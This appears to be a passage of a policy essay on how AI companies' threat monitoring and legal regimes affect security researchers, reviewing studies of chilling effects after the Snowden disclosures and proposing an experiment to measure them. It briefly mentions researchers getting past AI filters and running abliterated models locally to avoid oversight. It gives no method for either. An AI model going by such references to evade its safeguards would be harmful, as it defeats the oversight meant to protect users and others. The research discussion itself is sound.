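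Some foreign researchers can't fix the problem by buying a key. Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI imposes passkey rule for high-risk ChatGPT users* that OpenAI was also restricting access for "higher-risk entities and jurisdictions". This makes sense against state hackers, but it also affects the people in those countries who have most reason to test the software their governments use against them.

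The verification schemes exclude anonymous researchers by design. The student could use the filtered version of an AI model under an invented name, but to get help with her demonstration she would have to show the company her passport. A list of verified security researchers is valuable to defenders, but it would also interest police who wanted to know who can break into computer systems, or an employer with doubts about a member of staff. The schemes would be safer if the companies deleted the identity documents after the check, kept the list away from their threat intelligence teams, and published the share of applicants they refuse, by country. If the schemes stay as they are, the least trusting researchers will have a good reason to use an abliterated model on their own computers, where no company can see their research or any misuse.

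### Legal protection for good-faith research

A researcher who gets past a filter can still be prosecuted. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. The policy applies to researchers who access a computer "solely" to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to make that type of system safer. Someone who finds a flaw and demands money to keep quiet doesn't qualify.

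As in the FBI's rule on speech, the word "solely" is a weak point, because almost every researcher also wants something else, such as a degree, a fee or a reputation. A sensible prosecutor would ignore such motives. But the policy is only an instruction to federal prosecutors, so state prosecutors needn't follow it and companies can still sue under the same act. A new attorney general could withdraw it, as later ones rewrote Edward Levi's guidelines for the FBI. Prosecutors seldom announce the cases they decline, so there is no public record of the policy stopping a prosecution someone wanted.

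The student probably doesn't need it. She tested the flaw with her own web page, account and keys, so she didn't break into anything. A researcher who tests the same flaw on a bank's customer assistant is in a much weaker position unless the bank has invited such tests.

Copyright law has its own exemption for security research, which the US Copyright Office reviews every three years. In the 2024 review, petitioners asked for an exemption for research on the safety of generative AI, with support from academics and HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who find security flaws. The Office did not adopt it. It thought most of the researchers' difficulties, such as account bans, came from the companies' control of their own platforms and not from Section 1201. That was a fair reading of the law, and an exemption wouldn't have restored a banned researcher's account. The next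 review is in 2027, and GitHub is asking developers what to argue for.

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could affect researchers in many more countries. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states signed it in Hanoi the following October, including Britain but not the United States. It takes effect after 40 states ratify it. Its members must criminalise unauthorised access to computers and help one another collect electronic evidence. Police need a faster way to obtain evidence across borders, since ransomware gangs rarely live in the same country as their victims.

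EFF, Human Rights Watch and a coalition of technology companies that includes Microsoft opposed the draft convention. They objected that it allows states to limit the crime of unauthorised access to people with dishonest intent but does not require this, so a state can join and still prosecute a researcher who reported what she found. The text encourages governments to recognise the work of legitimate security researchers, but only as far as domestic law permits. The groups also objected to the range of offences it covers. States can use the convention to share electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years, whether or not it involved hacking, and some governments punish criticism that severely.

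Supporters reply that the convention may not be interpreted as permitting the suppression of human rights, and that a state may refuse a request it believes is meant to punish someone for political opinions. These protections depend on the state that receives the request, and governments that both jail dissidents have no reason to refuse each other. Critics also worry about a clause that requires member states to let their authorities order anyone who knows how a computer system works to help search it. At an AI company, that could be an engineer who maintains the prompt logs.

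## Studies of whether monitoring discourages lawful activity

The doctoral student has several reasons to keep her demonstration to herself, including a possible account ban or police file. If she gives up lawful work because she fears being watched or punished, researchers call that a chilling effect. The effect is hard to measure, though critics of monitoring often treat it as obvious. Researchers have to estimate how many searches and posts people would have made without that fear.

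### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Some described PRISM, a programme under Section 702 for collecting data from Google, Microsoft and other technology companies. The monitoring had gone on for years, but most people learned of it that month, so researchers could compare what people looked up before and after the disclosures.

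The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) tracked the combined monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", on a list DHS analysts used to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell by 19% after the 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

An average can mislead if views were already falling, so Penney also used an interrupted time series. This method fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

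views in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *dD*(*t* − *T*)

Here *T* is the month of the event, and *D* is 0 before it and 1 afterwards. Before the event, views start at *a* and change by *b* each month. The event immediately shifts views by *c* and changes the monthly trend by *d*. If people avoid a topic out of fear, *c* should be negative, and if that avoidance grows over time, *d* should be negative too.

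Penney found both an immediate drop and a lasting decline in views. Views had been rising by 41,421 a month before June 2013, then dropped at once by 693,617, or about 24%, and afterwards fell by 26,092 a month. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, which drew about 72,000 views in an ordinary month but about 930,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014, during Israeli operations in Gaza. Excluding it is reasonable because the fighting explains the spikes. But when Penney included it, the trend after June 2013 no longer turned downward, so his evidence for a lasting decline depends on leaving out one article.

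The method also assumes that the trend before June 2013 would have continued, so any other change that month will be mistaken for an effect of fear. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole dropped by about 15% in June. Penney subtracts this, which leaves a drop of about 10%. He also compared the 30 articles that raters found most sensitive with articles on security agencies, on infrastructure such as bridges, and on popular subjects such as *Breaking Bad*. Views of the sensitive articles fell by about 26% and views of the infrastructure articles by 2%. Views of the security articles fell by 19% in one version of the model and 7% in another, so how strongly they contrast with the sensitive articles depends on the version.

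None of these comparisons rules out the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the disclosures, as an explanation for the drop. A bombing increases traffic to articles on terrorism but not to articles on bridges, and a surge just before the disclosures raises the baseline from which the model measures the drop. The seasons may also matter, because the 17 months before the disclosures contain one summer and the 15 months after contain two. If readers, many of them students, look things up 20% less from June to August, the average would fall by almost 5% even without any surveillance.

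In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker tracked weekly Google searches for 282 terms through 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. The terms came from a DHS list, Google's most popular searches, and a list of embarrassing subjects. Close to 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get somebody into trouble. After the Snowden disclosures of June 2013, searches for the terms rated likeliest to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10%. Outside the United States, searches that could cause trouble with a friend also fell. Marthews and Tucker found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, which makes a purely seasonal explanation unlikely.

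An earlier version of the paper put the American fall at about 5%, according to Tucker's summary, which Wittes (2014) published as *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*. Some people on Twitter took the paper to mean that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called this reading "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

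Google releases search volume only as an index from 0 to 100, so nobody can convert the fall into a number of searches. The 161,876 observations all describe the same event, so a larger sample would not have helped if Google had changed its software that week. People who switched search engines can't explain much of the fall, since DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, had 0.4% of Google's traffic at the end of 2013.

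Sören Preibusch applied a similar design to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and to the number of people using Tor. Penney reports that Preibusch found behaviour changed at first but that the changes "faded quickly". The Tor figures are hard to interpret because the user count quintupled in the summer and autumn of 2013, and most of the new "users" were hijacked computers in a criminal network.

### Experiments with notices and news

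Experiments randomly assign who is told about surveillance, so outside events such as a bombing or a school holiday affect all groups alike. Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2016 experiment, described in Wayne State University's *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*, involved 255 people. Some saw a notice that the NSA might monitor their online activity. Participants then read an invented Facebook post about American air strikes and rated how willing they would be to comment on or share it.

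The notice affected only people who thought surveillance was justified, making them less willing to speak when they believed that most others disagreed with them. This is a surprising group to hold back, and the finding rests on few people. Dividing the 255 participants by notice, by opinion of surveillance and by whether they felt outnumbered would leave about 32 in each of eight groups. Participants were also only predicting what they would do.

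In a later experiment with 540 Americans, Stoycheff changed a website's privacy notice to mention either tracking cookies or content moderation. Both notices put people in a worse mood, but only the cookie notice made them less willing to express political views. Adding a national security justification eased some of the fear but did not make people more willing to speak.

*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, each participant received a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. In 70% of cases, chosen at random, both the notification and the article mentioned data collection. For example, one ordinary article reported an abortion ban in some US states, while the version that mentioned data collection reported that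 women were deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. Participants, who thought the study was about reading news, then rated how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the subject. They could also search for information about it and answer a personal question.

The articles on data collection lowered comfort with sharing opinions by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. They cut the odds of searching by 13%, so if 60% of people would otherwise have searched, about 57% still would have. They cut the odds of answering the personal question by 23%. A few people became more willing to speak, which the researchers call a "warming effect".

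The experiment is good evidence that such articles make people a little more cautious, but it is less clear why. The articles raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points on a five-point scale, a quarter the size of the change in their comfort with sharing opinions. Some of the effect may have come from the stories, since a report of women deleting health apps out of fear is more alarming than the text of a law. Festic and colleagues dropped two of the 19 topics because the articles on them had not raised the sense of being watched. They believe the true effect is larger, because participants trusted the university and already lived with constant data collection.

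Several studies found less of this effect. In Austria, 500 students, mostly women, learned how companies collect data and did not hold back as a result. In Germany, researchers compared more than seven million Facebook comments from before and after a law that made platforms remove illegal posts quickly. Facebook pages lost a slightly larger share of their comments to deletion, but people did not write fewer comments or milder ones. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found that opponents of the government were more afraid of it. They guarded their privacy more closely and then took a larger part in politics on Facebook, although some of the most frightened people may not have admitted anything to a pollster.

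### What writers, exiles and researchers report

In October 2013 PEN America, a writers' organisation, surveyed about 520 of its American members. About 16% had avoided writing or speaking on some subject, which The Intercept (2016) reported as one in six having curbed what they wrote. The 28% that Marthews and Tucker cite for self-censorship is the share who had cut back on social media. Members who worried about surveillance were probably more likely to reply.

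In *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017), Penney later asked more than 1,200 American internet users how they would react to different kinds of regulation. They said government surveillance and a personal legal notice would discourage them most. Some would also hold back if someone else in their social network received a notice. This is relevant to open-source programming, where one developer's arrest can frighten many who have done nothing similar. The situations were hypothetical, though, and people may be braver or more timid in real ones.

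Exiles describe the worst effects. Citizen Lab interviewed 18 people in Canada for a 2022 report and 85 women living in exile or diaspora for a 2024 report. After hacking, threats and smears, some left social media, stopped campaigning or cut off contact with relatives at home. Others carried on. The researchers looked for people whom governments had targeted, and people frightened into complete silence are unlikely to give interviews, so the interviews can't show how common silence is. The exiles also had more to fear than programmers whose posts an AI company scans, because their families were often within the government's reach.

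*Mapping Muslims*, a 2013 report by civil rights groups, drew on 57 interviews with Muslims in New York about the police department's informers in mosques and student associations. People avoided talking about politics and grew wary of newcomers. Forum members who discovered DarkBot, the chatbot that posed as an ordinary member, might likewise become wary of real beginners.

In a 2016 survey for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, 60% of security researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a software maker to disclose a flaw. Yet 92% generally did coordinate their disclosures in some way. In 2024 more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect good-faith testing of their models, partly because researchers feared losing their accounts. The letter is evidence that people who know the field are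 worried, but it doesn't show how many projects, if any, researchers gave up.

Open-source programmers should be easier to study, because a public repository records who changed the code and when. But comparing the number of contributions before and after the Tornado Cash sanctions of August 2022 would be misleading, because GitHub's takedown stopped work on the project there whether or not contributors were afraid. Cryptocurrency prices had also fallen by more than half since the previous November, which probably slowed many unrelated projects.

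A fairer test would compare programmers who worked on similar privacy tools that the Treasury had not named with programmers who worked on other cryptocurrency software. It would also have to check whether people who seemed to leave had moved to anonymous accounts. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that use of Tornado Cash fell after the sanctions, but this is little evidence of how they affected lawful programming. The order frightened some programmers, but it led Matthew Green, the professor who lost access to the code, to put a copy back online with EFF's help.

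### How large the effects are and how long they last

| Evidence | Size of the effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia reading (Penney) | About 24% at once, or 10% after subtracting the site-wide dip | The 15 months studied, without the Hamas article |
| Google searches (Marthews and Tucker) | Roughly 10% for terms that might cause trouble with the government | To the end of 2013, when the data stop |
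| Swiss experiment (Festic and colleagues) | 0.17 points out of 5 for sharing opinions | No clear build-up over six weeks |
| Survey of American writers | 16% avoided a subject, 28% cut back on social media | Not measured |
| Survey of 1,202 Swiss internet users | Between 20% and 45% held back, depending on the activity | Not measured |

The surveys seem to show much larger effects than the records of behaviour because they count people who changed what they did, while the records measure the change in total activity. A writer who avoided one subject once can truthfully say that she censored herself, even if her total output hardly changed. If 30% of people made a third fewer sensitive searches, the total would fall by 10%. That example is consistent with both kinds of evidence, though it doesn't prove that either is right.

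Stated fear is still an unreliable guide to behaviour. Most of the security researchers who worried about lawsuits kept disclosing flaws. Penney's raters, by contrast, said on average that they were slightly unlikely to avoid the 48 subjects if they knew the government was monitoring people online (2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5). If his result is sound, reading about those subjects fell by 10% or more, which suggests that some people were more cautious than they expected to be.

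The studies also differ on how long the effects last. Preibusch saw the changes fade within months, while Penney saw them continue. In the Swiss experiment, people randomly assigned more articles on data collection were not clearly less comfortable overall, though they were when searching. The effect of news reports may wear off as people return to their habits. Informers seem to do more lasting damage. Economists found that, long after reunification, people trusted others less in East German counties where the Stasi, the secret police, had kept more informers.

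An average can also hide who stops posting. On the student's forum of three hundred people, a 10% fall in posts might mean that everyone writes slightly less, or that the thirty people who test AI models have left, in which case the forum would have lost most of its value.

### The sceptics' case

In *The impact of online surveillance on behavior* (2017), Marthews and Tucker report that people changed their behaviour after the Snowden disclosures. They also consider the main objection, that a driver who panics at the sight of a police car might not care about a programme that collects everybody's data, because it implies no interest in him. The objection is still useful for judging AI monitors, because if personal attention is what frightens people, an archive of millions of posts should matter less than a list of "persons of interest" or a call to the police about one user's chat.

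Sceptics can also fairly say that advocates claim too much. Penney wrote in 2016 that his results were consistent with a chilling effect. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* he describes "clear and compelling evidence" that the threat of surveillance chilled tens of millions of people, perhaps more. The 48 articles he studied lost about 527,000 views a month, or about 7.9 million over the 15 months, and one person can account for many views. To reach tens of millions of people, he must therefore assume that people also avoided articles he did not study.

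Some restraint may be sensible. A programmer who stops pasting live API keys into a public forum loses nothing worth protecting. A fall in posts might also mean that criminals have left, which is the purpose of the monitoring, or that members are still talking but have moved to private channels.

The sceptics claim that visible policing can bring lawful users back. In Penney's 2017 survey, women seemed more willing to share content if a law against cyberbullying was in force. Better evidence comes from an experiment that J. Nathan Matias reported in 2019, covering 2,190 discussions in Reddit's science forum. Moderators posted the rules at the top of some discussions, chosen at random. Newcomers followed the rules more often, and their participation rose by about 70%. A forum overrun by people selling stolen AI accounts might similarly recover its honest members if the police removed the sellers.

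But the newcomers on Reddit could read the rules, and moderators enforced them for the forum's benefit. An AI threat monitor is usually an outsider that collects posts without announcing itself and uses them to protect other people. Stoycheff's cookie experiment suggests that people react differently to being moderated and being tracked. The sceptics' claim is therefore plausible for a monitor that publishes its rules and removes criminals, but there is little reason to believe it of one that works in secret.

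### A study that would test AI threat monitoring directly

None of these studies measures the effect of AI threat monitoring. The participants had learned about the NSA, cookies or data collection in general, but nobody had told them that an AI company might keep their forum posts or that its staff might report a chat to the police.

Monitoring that nobody knows about can't discourage anyone, so a direct test should change what people know. Researchers could recruit public forums on AI security and programming, with their moderators' consent, and assign them at random to one of three conditions:

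- no notice
- a true notice that AI companies and police may collect posts there
- the same notice with a list of limits, such as deletion after 90 days and a way to appeal

The forums without a notice would lose nothing, because outsiders may already be reading them. Comparing the forums that had only the plain notice with those that had none would show whether knowledge of monitoring discourages people. Comparing the two kinds of notice would show whether the limits reassure them. This matters because publishing a monitor's activities could frighten people away, though the Austrian experiment gives some hope that it wouldn't.

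Raters would count lawful posts on sensitive subjects, new demonstrations of security flaws and first posts by newcomers, without knowing which notice each forum had received. The researchers should keep the counts and delete usernames to avoid creating the kind of archive they were studying. They would need at least six months of data to see whether any effect faded, and would need to ask moderators whether regulars had moved to private channels.

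The number of forums depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), each condition needs about

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²*σ*² / *δ*²

forums, where *δ* is the change in the logarithm of the number of posts and *σ* is how much that change varies between forums anyway. If *σ* is 0.4, which is a guess, detecting a 10% fall takes about 226 forums in each condition. Detecting a 5% fall takes about 950. A study of twenty forums that found nothing would therefore be almost worthless as reassurance.

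AI companies could more easily test what people ask their systems, because they have the users and the logs. A company could show a random group of users a plain sentence such as "Our staff may read conversations that our filters flag and may report them to the police." It could then measure whether those users asked fewer lawful questions about medicine, law or security than the others. Because the company would prefer to find no effect, outside researchers should write the analysis plan before the test begins and have the right to publish the result.

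Without a company's help, researchers could ask volunteers to donate their chat histories and apply an interrupted time series to a dated event, such as the October 2026 arrest in Florida after Anthropic reported a user's chat. They could compare the results with those for Claude users in other countries, where the arrest got less attention. The weakness of this design is that people who willingly hand over their chat histories are probably the least worried about strangers reading them.
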